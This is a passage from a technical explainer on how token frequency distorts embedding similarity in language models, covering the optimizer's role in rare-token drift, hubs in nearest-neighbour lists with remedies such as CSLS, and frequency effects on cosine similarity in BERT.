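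Gating also made the cosines agree better with human ratings of word similarity. The correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.55 on MEN, a general benchmark, but only from 0.32 to 0.36 on a benchmark of pairs with rare words. This seems to be the limit of what such a correction can do for rare tokens, because it removes a misleading shared part of the vectors but can't supply contexts missing from the training data.

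### What the optimizer adds

The softmax gradient alone can't explain a drift of the whole vocabulary. At each position, the gradients of all the output embeddings add up to zero, as in the three-token example, where the movements were +0.3h, −0.2h and −0.1h. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so it leaves the mean output embedding where it started. Rare tokens can move together only if frequent tokens move the other way.

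Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, argue that the optimizer is the missing part of the explanation. Most language models train with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. In their measurements, this average was roughly proportional to token frequency. A token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore gets steps about 100 times larger for the same gradient.

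In the three-token example, suppose the tokens' frequencies are in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1. Adam then multiplies their steps by 1, 2 and 4, up to a common factor. The movements become +0.3h, −0.4h and −0.4h, which add up to −0.5h. A position where the rarest token is the target would move the mean the other way, but such positions are uncommon. As long as the model overestimates rare tokens, the enlarged pushes outweigh the pulls on frequent tokens, and the whole vocabulary drifts away from the average context vector.

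Coupled Adam replaces each output embedding's running average with the mean over the vocabulary, so all tokens get the same effective learning rate. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained models with standard Adam and Coupled Adam, and also used SGD for the embeddings of their smallest model.

| Model and training data | Embedding optimizer | Mean embedding's norm ÷ average norm | Average cosine this implies | Correlation with human ratings |
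|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | Adam | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 125 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | SGD | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 125 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| 2.6 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | Adam | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 2.6 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | Coupled Adam | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

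The implied cosines are the squared ratios, as in the RoBERTa example. The SGD and Coupled Adam results support the explanation, because both methods keep the sum of the gradients at zero and both almost eliminated the shared part in the small model. Under ordinary Adam, the correlation with human ratings was 0.05. A shared part of the same relative size in every token would raise all the cosines but preserve their order, so it couldn't lower the correlation this much. Its relative size must therefore have varied between tokens, as one would expect if rare tokens drifted further.

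The effect was much smaller in the larger model, where cosines under ordinary Adam still agreed fairly well with the ratings. Coupled Adam didn't always improve prediction. The two larger models predicted slightly worse with it when trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and very slightly better with four times as much data.

### Tied and separate embeddings

All of this applies to output embeddings. If a model keeps its input embeddings in a separate matrix, each one gets a gradient only when its token appears in the text, so unseen tokens end up arranged differently in the two matrices.

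| Matrix | What moves the vector of a token that never appears | Expected geometry of such tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate output | The push away from other tokens' contexts | Similar directions |
| Tied | The same push | Similar directions |
| Separate input | Weight decay, if the developers use it | Near their random directions, so almost perpendicular |

An unseen token can therefore have many close neighbours in one matrix of a model and none in the other. The nearly perpendicular input embeddings that Jia and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B, an untied model, fit this pattern. Some further evidence comes from a 2024 study by Machina and Mercer, cited by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, which found large Pythia models to be more isotropic than similar models and attributed this to their separate matrices. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tying also causes the small shift that remains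 under Coupled Adam, but they didn't test this. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without tying and compare the mean embeddings.

Rare tokens do appear sometimes, and Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, estimate how often their input embeddings get a gradient. If a token makes up a share f of the text and each training step contains n tokens, the expected number of updates in τ steps is

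τ(1 − (1 − f)ⁿ)

which is about τfn when f is very small. Their example is a model trained on 200 billion tokens in steps of 16,384. A token that appears only once in the whole of WikiText-103 would get about 1,660 updates. They list 1.66 billion updates for the most common tokens, but the approximation breaks down there, because training has only about 12.2 million steps. The correct ratio between common and rare is about 7,000 to 1 in updates, although it is a million to 1 in occurrences.

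Jaiswal and colleagues found that in a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, the norms of the rarest tokens' embeddings kept shrinking during training while those of common tokens grew. Weight decay would cause the shrinkage if rare tokens were updated too infrequently to counteract it. Short vectors can be close in Euclidean distance without pointing in similar directions. For example, two perpendicular vectors of norm 0.2 are 0.28 apart, while two vectors of norm 1 with a cosine of 0.9 are 0.45 apart. Rare tokens in a separate input matrix could therefore look tightly grouped by Euclidean distance but unrelated by cosine.

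In Pythia 12B, Papadimitriou and Prince found that distances between words matched much more closely across the input and output embedding matrices for frequent words than for less frequent ones. A quick test of a proposed group of rare tokens is to check whether they are close together in both matrices, since the push from the softmax acts directly on only the output matrix.

### Frequency regions in trained models

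Researchers noticed that embeddings group by frequency before anyone worked out how the softmax contributes. Mu and Viswanath (2018) found that the main directions of variation in word2vec embeddings corresponded to word frequency. In the same year, Gong and colleagues reported that embeddings were biased towards frequency and proposed an adversarial training method, FRAGE, to counter it. Yu and colleagues describe this bias as rare and frequent tokens occupying separate regions of the space. Word2vec embeddings show that such regions can exist without a narrow cone, so an average cosine near zero doesn't rule out grouping by frequency.

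BERT's input embeddings have a similar structure. The blog post *How word frequency affects language models* breaks the embedding matrix down into its main directions and correlates tokens' positions along each one with their frequency. The correlations were up to about 0.25 for the strongest directions. The post proposes that the skewed frequencies of natural language, together with the softmax loss, cause strong anisotropy. As support, it notes that ELECTRA, which doesn't train by predicting tokens from the whole vocabulary, has more evenly spread contextual vectors than the other models compared.

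The softmax mechanism can't fully explain anisotropy in contextual vectors. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) examined models that read and predict single characters or bytes, so their vocabularies have no long list of rare words. Their contextual vectors still seemed even more anisotropic than those of ordinary models. The mechanism therefore explains embedding matrices better than it explains the vectors inside the layers.

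Papadimitriou and Prince provide the most detailed evidence on input embeddings in larger models. They followed 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the pairwise distances in one representation with those in another. They divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten bands of 100, then compared the distances within each band at every checkpoint with the final distances.

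The 100 most frequent words settled into their final arrangement considerably faster than the next 100, even though the less frequent words changed more per occurrence. The most frequent words occurred so often that their small changes added up sooner.

Only the top 100 words lost all trace of their random starting arrangement. In the other bands, pairs that started closer together tended to end closer together, and this tendency was stronger for less frequent words. The lowest band stops at rank 1,000, so even its words are fairly common, and the experiment doesn't measure really rare tokens. Those tokens probably keep at least as much of their starting arrangement, since the model sees them far less often.

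Part of a rare word's neighbour list may be left over from the model's random initialization. Initialization makes it partly arbitrary which rare tokens are slightly closer than others, but it doesn't make them close in general, because random vectors are nearly perpendicular. Training a second model on the same data from a different random initialization would show which neighbours are stable.

Papadimitriou and Prince found that tokens grouped steadily by frequency rank, and this continued long after the match with human similarity ratings had levelled off. The pairs that moved furthest apart late in training fit this trend because many combined a common word with an uncommon fragment, such as "of" and "teasp". These pairs moved apart by at most 0.18 on the study's distance scale, less than the largest decrease of 0.48.

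The push from the softmax can't directly explain this trend, because both models have input matrices separate from their output matrices. Input embeddings might come to reflect frequency because later layers can use it to make predictions, or because words of similar frequency tend to appear in similar kinds of text. Papadimitriou and Prince's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Whatever its cause, the trend makes frequency a confound in input embeddings too.

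### Movement during training is a different measure

In Pythia and SmolLM2, Bernas and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.5 between a token's log frequency and its spread around its own mean position during training. The correlation was weaker in EuroBERT, at about −0.2 with 210 million parameters and +0.1 with 610 million. Because the spread is measured for each token separately, these correlations are not evidence about how close different tokens are to each other.

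Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT differs because it learned by filling in masked words in text where half the words were masked, and because its developers balanced the languages in its data. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't separate them because EuroBERT differs from the other models in both respects.

A token's spread does not indicate how far it is from any other token. If two rare tokens start at (0, 1) and (0.1, 1) and both drift 5 units to the right during training, each has a large spread, yet they are never more than 0.1 apart. Two frequent tokens that stay fixed at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have no spread, but they are 2 apart and point in opposite directions. A correlation of −0.5 between frequency and spread is therefore compatible with rare tokens being close together or far apart.

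A large spread across checkpoints can come from steady drift as well as random movement. Bernas and colleagues treat the checkpoints as samples scattered around a stable position, but an embedding that moves steadily in a straight line is also far from its average position most of the time. The shrinking norms that Jaiswal and colleagues found for rare tokens are an example of steady drift. Plotting each token's distance from its final position against training time would separate drift from scatter. Measuring closeness requires comparing different tokens at the same checkpoint.

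## Tokens that appear in too many neighbour lists

Another problem with comparing tokens at a single checkpoint is that a few tokens can be among the nearest neighbours of thousands of others, including many unrelated ones. This is easy to miss when looking up one token, because such a neighbour seems like an isolated oddity until it appears in many other lists.

### Counting list appearances

The k-occurrence of an item x, written N_k(x), is the number of other items that have x among their k nearest neighbours. An item with a very high k-occurrence is a hub, and one with a k-occurrence of zero is an antihub. With four tokens and k = 1, if D is the nearest neighbour of A, B and C, and A is the nearest neighbour of D, then D has a k-occurrence of 3, A has 1, and B and C have 0.

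Every list has exactly k places, so the average k-occurrence is always k, and a hub's extra places come at the expense of other items. The usual summary of how unequal the counts are is their skewness, the average of

((N_k(x) − μ) / σ)³

where μ is the mean of the counts and σ their standard deviation. It is 0 if the counts are symmetric around the mean and positive if a few items have very high counts. For the four tokens it is 0.82.

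### Why high dimensions produce hubs

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another point by Euclidean distance. The skewness of these counts was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.06 in 20 and 19.21 in 100, so in high dimensions a few points, called hubs, appeared in far more neighbour lists than the rest. These points have no meaning or frequency, so the hubs come from the geometry alone.

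Part of the explanation is the concentration of distances: as the number of dimensions grows, all distances between points tend to become nearly equal. Two random points from a standard normal distribution are on average 2.3 apart in 3 dimensions and 24.5 apart in 300. The standard deviation is about 1 in both cases, so it falls from over 40% of the average distance to about 4%. When distances vary so little, a point that is only slightly closer than average to other points can appear in many neighbour lists.

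In high dimensions, points near the mean of the data tend to appear in more neighbour lists. If positions are measured from the mean, the squared distance between a query q and a candidate x is ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2(q · x). The first term is the same for every candidate, and ‖x‖² doesn't depend on the query, so a candidate with a small ‖x‖ is closer to every query, other things being equal. In 100 dimensions, a point two standard deviations closer to the mean than usual is on average about 13.1 from the other points, while a typical point is about 14.1 from them. In 3 dimensions this hardly matters, because each of the 10,000 points has others right next to it. Radovanović and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between a point's k-occurrence and its distance from the mean in 3 dimensions, and −0.87 in 100.

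Real data is less extreme than random data. Across 50 datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness correlated more strongly with intrinsic dimension (0.80), an estimate of how many dimensions the data varies in, than with the number of dimensions (0.62). A model whose vectors have 4,096 components may therefore have fewer hubs than random data with as many dimensions. Real data also tends to form clusters, and its hubs are usually near the centre of a cluster rather than the centre of the whole dataset.

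Cosine similarity removes much of this effect in random data because it ignores vector length. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports that the skewness for normally distributed points rose to 11.62 in its highest-dimensional test, but only to 0.37 after scaling every vector to length 1. High dimensionality alone is therefore not enough to explain any large hubs in a trained model's cosine neighbour lists.

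### Hubs in next-token prediction

In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) looked for hubs in five language models: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. They used three sets of 50,000 contexts, one each from Bookcorpus (novels), WikiText-103 and Pile10k (a sample of the Pile). Each context was 20 consecutive words or punctuation marks. With k set to 10, they called an item a hub if it appeared in at least 100 neighbour lists.

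They first compared a context vector with every output embedding, as a model does when it predicts the next token. The neighbours of a context are the ten tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the distance from context x to token y is 1 − p(y | x), where p is the model's probability.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that this distance doesn't concentrate as the dimension grows. The probabilities add up to 1, so the average distance over a vocabulary of V tokens is always 1 − 1/V. The distances can become nearly equal only if the model gives every token a probability close to 1/V in every context, which a trained model doesn't do. The proof rules out concentration as a cause of hubs, but hubs can still have other causes.

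All five models had very large hubs. The preprint lists between 493 and 547 hubs for each combination of model and dataset, with a skewness of at least 40. In every combination, at least one token was among the ten most likely for more than 10,000 of the 50,000 contexts. The top hubs were newlines, commas, "the", "and" and other very common tokens.

Among the hubs, k-occurrence had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.79 with the token's frequency in the corpus that the contexts came from. Frequencies from a different corpus gave weaker correlations. For Pythia's predictions on Pile10k, the correlation was 0.71 with counts from Pile10k but 0.25 with counts from Bookcorpus. The models therefore give high probability to different tokens depending on the kind of text they are given. Pythia learned to do this during training. On Bookcorpus, its correlation rose from 0.39 after 512 steps to 0.72 at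 the end.

Models' top predictions were right more often when the predicted token was a hub. Pythia's accuracy on Pile10k was 39% for hubs and 28% for other tokens, and the gap was between 5 and 11 percentage points in nearly all the other cases. Being a hub may not itself make a prediction better, since common tokens are easier to predict anyway, but the higher accuracy does show that these hubs aren't errors to remove. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about outlier dimensions, a few components of a model's vectors that favour frequent tokens.

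### Hubs among vocabulary entries

Researchers studying semantic groups usually compare tokens with one another, which the model never does when it predicts. Nielsen and colleagues made this comparison with the output embeddings of the same five models. They used Euclidean distance on both the original vectors and vectors scaled to length 1. On the scaled vectors, it gives the same ranking as cosine similarity.

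| Model | Euclidean: hubs | Largest k-occurrence | Share of all list places | Cosine ranking: hubs | Largest k-occurrence | Share of all list places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 219 | 7,010 | 67% | 213 | 480 | 8% |
| OLMo | 182 | 16,758 | 57% | 2 | 153 | under 0.1% |
| OPT | 121 | 49,567 | 70% | 131 | 17,868 | 17% |
| Mistral | 92 | 15,492 | 48% | 42 | 5,908 | 23% |
| Llama | 154 | 75,630 | 63% | 157 | 9,633 | 23% |

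The shares are approximate and are calculated from the hubs' average k-occurrence and the size of each vocabulary. In Llama, about 0.1% of the vocabulary fills almost two thirds of all Euclidean neighbour lists. In OPT, one token appears in nearly every list. Switching to cosine reduces the share in all five models, so differences in vector length probably account for much of the Euclidean problem. However, the switch nearly solves the problem only in OLMo.

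Most of these hubs are junk tokens. In Pythia, the top Euclidean hubs are newlines followed by long runs of spaces. In OPT, they include padding and mask markers, control characters and a filler entry called "madeupword0000". In OLMo, they are "remn", "glimp", "supernat", "taxp" and "careg", which look like the leftover fragments that Sun and colleagues found in other tokenizers. There is no reason to expect any of these to be close in meaning to thousands of other tokens.

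Concentration of distances doesn't fully explain the hubs. Nielsen and colleagues found concentration in the output matrices of Pythia and OPT, but OLMo, Mistral and Llama also had hubs, even though some pairs of their tokens were almost no distance apart. Pythia's checkpoints also suggest that the cosine hubs come from training. The number of dimensions stayed the same, but there were no cosine hubs after 512, 4,000 or 16,000 steps, 8 after 64,000 and 213 in the final model.

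The shared direction of unused tokens may explain these hubs. In the earlier example with a shared part of length s = 1 and individual parts of length e = 3, two ordinary tokens had a cosine of 0.10. If an unused token has only the shared part, its cosine with any ordinary token is s/√(s² + e²), or 0.32. It would then be the nearest neighbour of every ordinary token that had no higher cosine with another token. No one seems to have tested this on the hubs in these five models, but measuring each hub's cosine with the mean embedding would be an easy way to do so.

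### Why hub size doesn't track frequency

Among the hubs in these vocabulary comparisons, Nielsen and colleagues found no good correlation between k-occurrence and frequency. With Euclidean distance, the rank correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.05. A correlation calculated only among hubs is a poor test of whether rare tokens cause trouble.

Many of the hubs never occur in the corpora used to count tokens. In Pythia, most have a count of zero in Pile10k. For Llama, the correlation can't be used to detect an effect of frequency on either WikiText-103 or Bookcorpus. It is undefined because all 154 Euclidean hubs have the same frequency within each corpus, almost certainly zero.

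Suppose 2,500 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 have a count of zero, and 100 of these are the only hubs. Frequency can't predict which hub is largest, because all 100 have the same count. But it is strongly related to whether a token is a hub, since 4% of the zero-count tokens are hubs and none of the other 47,500 are. The right test compares the share of hubs in each frequency band across the whole vocabulary.

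The zero counts don't prove that these tokens were rare in training either. Bookcorpus is all in lower case, so a token with a capital letter has a count of zero there however common it is elsewhere. Long runs of spaces after a newline are unusual in novels, but they occur as indentation in code, which the Pile contains. Nielsen and colleagues compared the prediction hubs of Pythia and OLMo with counts from the full training corpora, but they compared the vocabulary hubs only with counts from the three smaller corpora. Repeating the vocabulary analysis with the training counts would show whether these hubs were rare in training.

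### Finding the hubs behind a neighbour list

The first step in diagnosis is to compute N₁₀ for every token in the vocabulary, using the same matrix and similarity measure as the claim under test and leaving each token out of its own list. Counting only within the thirty or so tokens of interest would miss hubs elsewhere in the vocabulary. The software package *scikit-hubness* (2019) can measure and reduce hubness, and it includes approximate methods for large datasets.

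Skewness is worth reporting, but a single token can dominate it. In OPT, skewness is higher for the cosine ranking (188) than for Euclidean distance (134), even though hubs take up a much smaller share of the cosine lists. *GICDM* (2026), which deals with hubness in the evaluation of generative models, uses two other measures, the share of antihubs and the average k-occurrence of the top 1% of items, divided by k. The share of list places that belong to hubs is also easy to interpret.

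The next step is to list the fifty or so largest hubs and look them up in the covariate table.

| What the largest hubs have in common | Likely reason | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| They fail the checks for under-trained tokens | Training hardly shaped their vectors | Exclude them and recompute the lists |
| They have short vectors and are hubs only by Euclidean distance | The measure favours short vectors | Repeat the analysis with cosine |
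| They are fragments or runs of spaces with low counts | The tokenizer rarely produces them | Test their training status and report them separately |
| They are common, well-trained words | They may be central to a real group | Read the lists they appear in |

The final check is to count how many places hubs take in the neighbour lists behind the claim. If a supposed group of legal terms has 300 list places and hubs fill 120 of them, only the remaining 180 are worth interpreting. Four shared neighbours are little evidence that two legal terms are similar if those four also appear in the lists of half the vocabulary.

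### Exclusion, mutual neighbours and local scaling

Excluding a hub means removing it from the candidates before computing the lists, so that the next-closest token takes its place. Deleting it from finished lists would leave some lists shorter than others. Tokens should be excluded for their training status or form, using criteria decided in advance. Excluding tokens merely because they appear in many lists could remove the most typical members of a real group. Recomputing the k-occurrences afterwards is also worthwhile, since other tokens may become hubs once the largest are gone.

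Another remedy is to keep only mutual neighbours, pairs in which each token is in the other's list. *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* (Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues, 2012) points out that hubs make many neighbour relations one-sided. A token in 5,000 lists has only ten neighbours in its own list, so at most ten of those 5,000 relations can be mutual. Keeping only mutual neighbours therefore removes nearly all of a hub's influence, without having to identify the hubs first. However, some tokens lose all their neighbours, including every antihub, since an antihub is in no other token's list.

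Local scaling keeps every pair but adjusts its distance for how crowded the space is around each token. One common version replaces the distance d(x, y) with

1 − exp(−d(x, y)² / (σₓσᵧ))

where σₓ and σᵧ are the distances from x and y to their own kth nearest neighbours. Suppose a query with σ = 1.1 is 1.0 away from a hub with σ = 0.5 and 1.1 away from an ordinary token with σ = 1.2. The scaled distances are 0.84 for the hub and 0.60 for the ordinary token, so the order reverses. Schnitzer and colleagues also propose mutual proximity, which rates a pair as close if their distance is small by the standards of both items. In a survey of such methods, Feldbauer and Flexer (2018), in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*, distinguish these repairs of one-sided relations from centring, which targets the advantage of being near the mean.

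### Cross-domain similarity local scaling

Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) applies a similar idea to cosine similarity. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) introduced it for matching words between two languages, where a few words in the target language would otherwise come out as the translation of many unrelated ones. For a word x in one language and y in the other,

CSLS(x, y) = 2cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

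where r(x) is the average cosine between x and its k nearest neighbours in the other language, and r(y) is the same for y in the opposite direction. To use it on a single vocabulary, one can compute both averages within the same matrix, leaving out the token itself.

When ranking candidates for one query, r(x) is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the order, as *Improving Word Translation via Two-Stage Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes. The correction comes entirely from r(y), which is high for a token that has many close neighbours. Here is an invented example with r(x) = 0.42:

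| Candidate | Cosine with x | r(y) | CSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk token | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 − 0.42 − 0.60 = −0.02 |
| Synonym | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.42 − 0.40 = 0.08 |
| Isolated token | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.76 − 0.42 − 0.25 = 0.09 |

Cosine ranks the junk token first. CSLS ranks it last, but also moves the isolated token slightly above the synonym, because it rewards candidates that have few close neighbours. It therefore helps to read the corrected lists as well as check that the hubs are gone. Excluding under-trained tokens before computing r also helps, since they would otherwise inflate the averages of the ordinary tokens near them.

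Most of the evidence for CSLS comes from translation, where a dictionary shows which answers are right. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applied CSLS with ten neighbours to embeddings from recent language models and found that it ranked the correct translation first more often than plain cosine did. In *ADELT* (2023), which matches function names between programming frameworks, CSLS made no significant difference when translating from PyTorch to Keras and made the results worse in the other direction, so the final system doesn't use it. A study of a single vocabulary has no such dictionary, but it can test whether CSLS improves agreement with human similarity ratings.

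CSLS also can't break up a group of rare tokens that are all about equally close to one another. In the earlier example of a shared part, a rare token had a cosine of 0.90 with an unrelated rare token and 0.25 with its frequent synonym. Suppose r(y) is 0.90 for the unrelated token and 0.40 for the synonym. Leaving out the constant r(x), their scores are 0.90 and 0.10, so the unrelated token still ranks first. The tokens in such a group needn't be hubs, because each can appear in about as many neighbour lists as any other, so a vocabulary with no hubs can still be grouped by frequency.

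### When to keep a hub

Nielsen and colleagues advise against correcting for hubs when the question is what a model predicts. A researcher who lists the most likely next tokens in legal and medical texts will find "the" in both sets of lists, and this accurately describes the model. Comparing each token's probability with its average over other texts is a better way to find out what is distinctive about legal texts than deleting the common tokens.

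A hub is worth keeping in a comparison of vocabulary entries if it is well trained and the lists it appears in make sense. For example, "disease" might be close to hundreds of illness names because it is near the centre of that group, which would be consistent with what Radovanović and colleagues found about clusters. Removing it would make the group look looser than it is. If "disease" appeared just as often in the lists of programming terms and place names, we could infer little about medicine from its position. Comparing how often it appears in the lists of a few unrelated topics would distinguish the two cases.

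## Why frequent words can look too dissimilar in context

Rare tokens tend to look too similar in vocabulary tables. In contextual models, each occurrence of a word has its own vector, and the vectors for a common word can look too dissimilar, both from each other and from those of other words. Most of the evidence comes from BERT, which dates from 2018, so it is partly of historical interest.

### The tests on BERT

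Two occurrences of a word may have a low cosine because their meanings differ, so a test for bias needs pairs whose similarity people have judged. Zhou and colleagues used Word-in-Context (WiC), a dataset of sentence pairs that share a target word, with expert labels for whether the word means the same in both. For example, "carry" is labelled "different" in "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water", while "avoid" is labelled "same" in "I try to avoid the company of gamblers" and "We avoided the ball".

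They averaged each target word's vectors over BERT's last four layers and estimated its training frequency from Wikipedia and a corpus of books. They then fitted a linear regression of cosine similarity on log frequency, separately for same-meaning and different-meaning pairs. Every pair in a group has the same human label, so the label can't explain a frequency effect within that group.

They repeated the analysis on the Stanford Contextualized Word Similarity dataset (SCWS), in which people rated the similarity of word pairs from 1 to 10. Some pairs contain two different words, such as "dance" and "sing".

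| Pairs | Number | Variance in cosine explained by frequency alone | Change in cosine per doubling of frequency | Same, with all controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC, same meaning | 2,710 | 14% | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| WiC, different meaning | 2,713 | 13% | −0.014 | −0.013 |
| SCWS, same word | 214 | 12% | −0.020 | −0.016 |
| SCWS, different words | 1,406 | 6% | −0.011 | −0.008 |

For WiC, the controls were the word's number of senses in the dictionary WordNet, whether it was a noun or a verb, and whether both sentences used the same form of it. For SCWS, they were the number of senses and the human rating. Higher frequency went with lower cosine similarity in all four groups, and the controls weakened this effect only a little. Among same-meaning pairs, using the same form in both sentences raised the cosine by 0.056, about as much as halving the word's frequency six times.

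Word frequencies differ by many doublings, so a change of 0.01 per doubling adds up. According to the fitted lines for WiC, a word with about 1,000 training occurrences has an average cosine of 0.90 for same-meaning pairs and 0.86 for different-meaning pairs. For a word with about a million occurrences, the averages are 0.79 and 0.72. A rare word used in two different senses therefore tends to get a higher cosine than a common word used twice in the same sense.

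This makes a single cut-off unreliable. Zhou and colleagues used WiC's training set to tune a threshold of 0.8 and counted every pair above it as having the same meaning. The resulting labels matched the experts' on 66% of a separate set of pairs. Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged 54% of pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25% scored above the threshold.

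Word frequency doesn't help much in correcting the scores for individual pairs. Zhou and colleagues used a regression to predict the SCWS ratings from cosine, number of senses and whether the two words were the same. It explained 44.3% of the variance, and adding frequency raised this to 44.6%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a linear correction for frequency wouldn't solve the problem. Later work tried discounting the norms of frequent words instead.

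### How spread lowers the cosine

Zhou and colleagues examined whether frequent words look too dissimilar because the vectors for their occurrences are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten occurrences from Wikipedia and computed the radius of the smallest sphere containing all ten vectors. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with log frequency.

Radius predicts cosine imperfectly because it depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. In a subset of 10,000 words, average norm also rose with frequency (correlation 0.68), so some of the growth in radius may not affect cosine. Across the WiC pairs, radius explained 17% of the variance in cosine.

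They also gave a two-dimensional geometric argument for why a larger sphere can lower a word's cosine with another vector, but they said it doesn't explain why a frequent word has a low cosine with itself across contexts. An identity from elementary statistics makes the connection clearer. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) applied it to contextual vectors in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*.

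Let x₁, …, xₙ be the vectors of a word's n occurrences and μ their mean. Each vector is the mean plus a deviation, so

‖xᵢ‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ · (xᵢ − μ) + ‖xᵢ − μ‖²

The deviations average to zero, so the middle term disappears on averaging over the occurrences. This leaves

Q = M + V

where Q is the mean squared norm of the vectors, M is the squared norm of their mean, and V is their variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean.

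The average dot product over all pairs of occurrences is μ · μ, which is M. If every occurrence has the same norm, √Q, the product of any two norms is Q, so the average cosine is M/Q. Suppose two words both have Q = 100, but the first has M = 70 and V = 30, while the second has M = 50 and V = 50. The average cosine between occurrences of the same word is then 0.70 for the first and 0.50 for the second. The second word's occurrences have the same norm as the first's but point in more varied directions.

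The same reasoning covers comparisons between different words. The average dot product between occurrences of words A and B is μ_A · μ_B, so if both words have the same Q and all norms are equal,

average cosine = cos(μ_A, μ_B) × √(M_A M_B) / Q

If the mean vectors of two words have a cosine of 0.8, the average cosine between occurrences of one word and occurrences of the other is 0.56 when both words have M = 70, but only 0.40 when both have M = 50. Greater spread can therefore make two frequent words look less similar than two rare words whose mean vectors are equally close.

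Yamagiwa and Shimodaira give an example from the sixth layer of BERT. The tokens "once" and "winked" have nearly the same Q, at 494 and 486, but M is 240 for "once" and 405 for "winked". If all of a token's embeddings had the same norm, their average cosine would be 0.49 for "once" and 0.83 for "winked". Across BERT's vocabulary, M fell and V rose in the middle layer as frequency increased, while Q hardly changed.

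The number of occurrences in the sample can create a similar pattern by itself. The average of M/Q includes each occurrence paired with itself, which has a cosine of 1. Leaving out these pairs gives

(nM/Q − 1) / (n − 1)

With ten occurrences and M/Q = 0.50, the average similarity between distinct occurrences is 0.44. With a single occurrence, M equals Q and the word appears to have no spread. A researcher who uses every occurrence in a corpus will therefore overestimate the consistency of rare words. Sampling the same number of occurrences for each word, as Zhou and colleagues did when measuring the spheres, avoids this.

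The assumption of equal norms is also safer in some models than in others. In the middle layers of BERT and RoBERTa, Q was almost constant across tokens, so V fell by about 1 whenever M rose by 1. In GPT-2, V fell by only about 0.2 for the same rise in M, and M explained at most about half of the variance in V. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira think this is because BERT and RoBERTa normalize each layer's output, while GPT-2 normalizes the input to each block of a layer. Llama and Qwen models resemble GPT-2 in this respect.

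Scaling each occurrence to length 1 before taking the mean makes the assumption unnecessary, because Q is then exactly 1 and the average cosine is exactly M. The square root of M is the mean resultant length, a standard measure of how tightly a set of directions clusters.

### More senses, or more varied contexts?

Frequent words tend to have more senses and to appear in more kinds of text. If this is why their vectors spread out, the low cosines may accurately reflect how people use these words. The identity relates cosine to spread but doesn't explain the spread, so we can't use it to determine whether this is the cause.

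Zhou and colleagues' regressions provide some evidence that the number of senses isn't the whole explanation. Among the same-meaning pairs in WiC, the number of senses had no significant effect after all the controls were added (p = 0.145), while the effect of frequency hardly changed. For the radius of the sphere, frequency by itself explained 48% of the variance across the words in WiC, senses by themselves explained 45%, and the two together explained 58%. About 13 percentage points are therefore due only to frequency and 11 only to senses. The other 34, which are most of the explained variance, could be due to either, because the regression can't separate the two where they overlap.

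Sense counts are also a crude control. Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *A New Formulation of Zipf's Meaning-Frequency Law through Contextual Diversity*, point out that dictionaries disagree about how many meanings a word has. A count also treats a word used in one sense 99% of the time the same as a word whose senses are equally common. Ehara (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth*, cites earlier work in which sense counts averaged over groups of words rose with frequency, but frequency predicted the counts for individual words very poorly. When a control is this noisy, the coefficient for frequency can include some of the effect of real differences in meaning.

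The regressions also leave out the number of tokens in each word. BERT's tokenizer splits most words with fewer than about 10,000 occurrences in the training data, and split words tend to have higher cosines, so some of the apparent frequency effect may come from the tokenizer. WiC's "same meaning" label also allows for very different contexts, as with the gamblers and the ball.

The earlier study *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* tested the effect of varied contexts more directly. In sentences from Wikipedia, the United States had a cosine of at least 0.7 with only one other country on average, compared with 23 for Peru and 37 for Algeria. North American countries also had the largest spheres. The study then put every country name into identical sentences, such as one about wanting to visit a country and try its food. The spheres for African, Oceanian, Central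 American and Caribbean countries were still 10–15% smaller than those for North American countries.

The test sentences were identical, so differences between them can't explain this result. However, the comparison was between regions, and country names differ in more than frequency. The United States also appeared in a wider range of contexts in BERT's training data, so BERT may have learned to adapt its vector more to the surrounding text. Using identical test sentences doesn't separate the effect of a word's frequency in training from the effect of its range of contexts.

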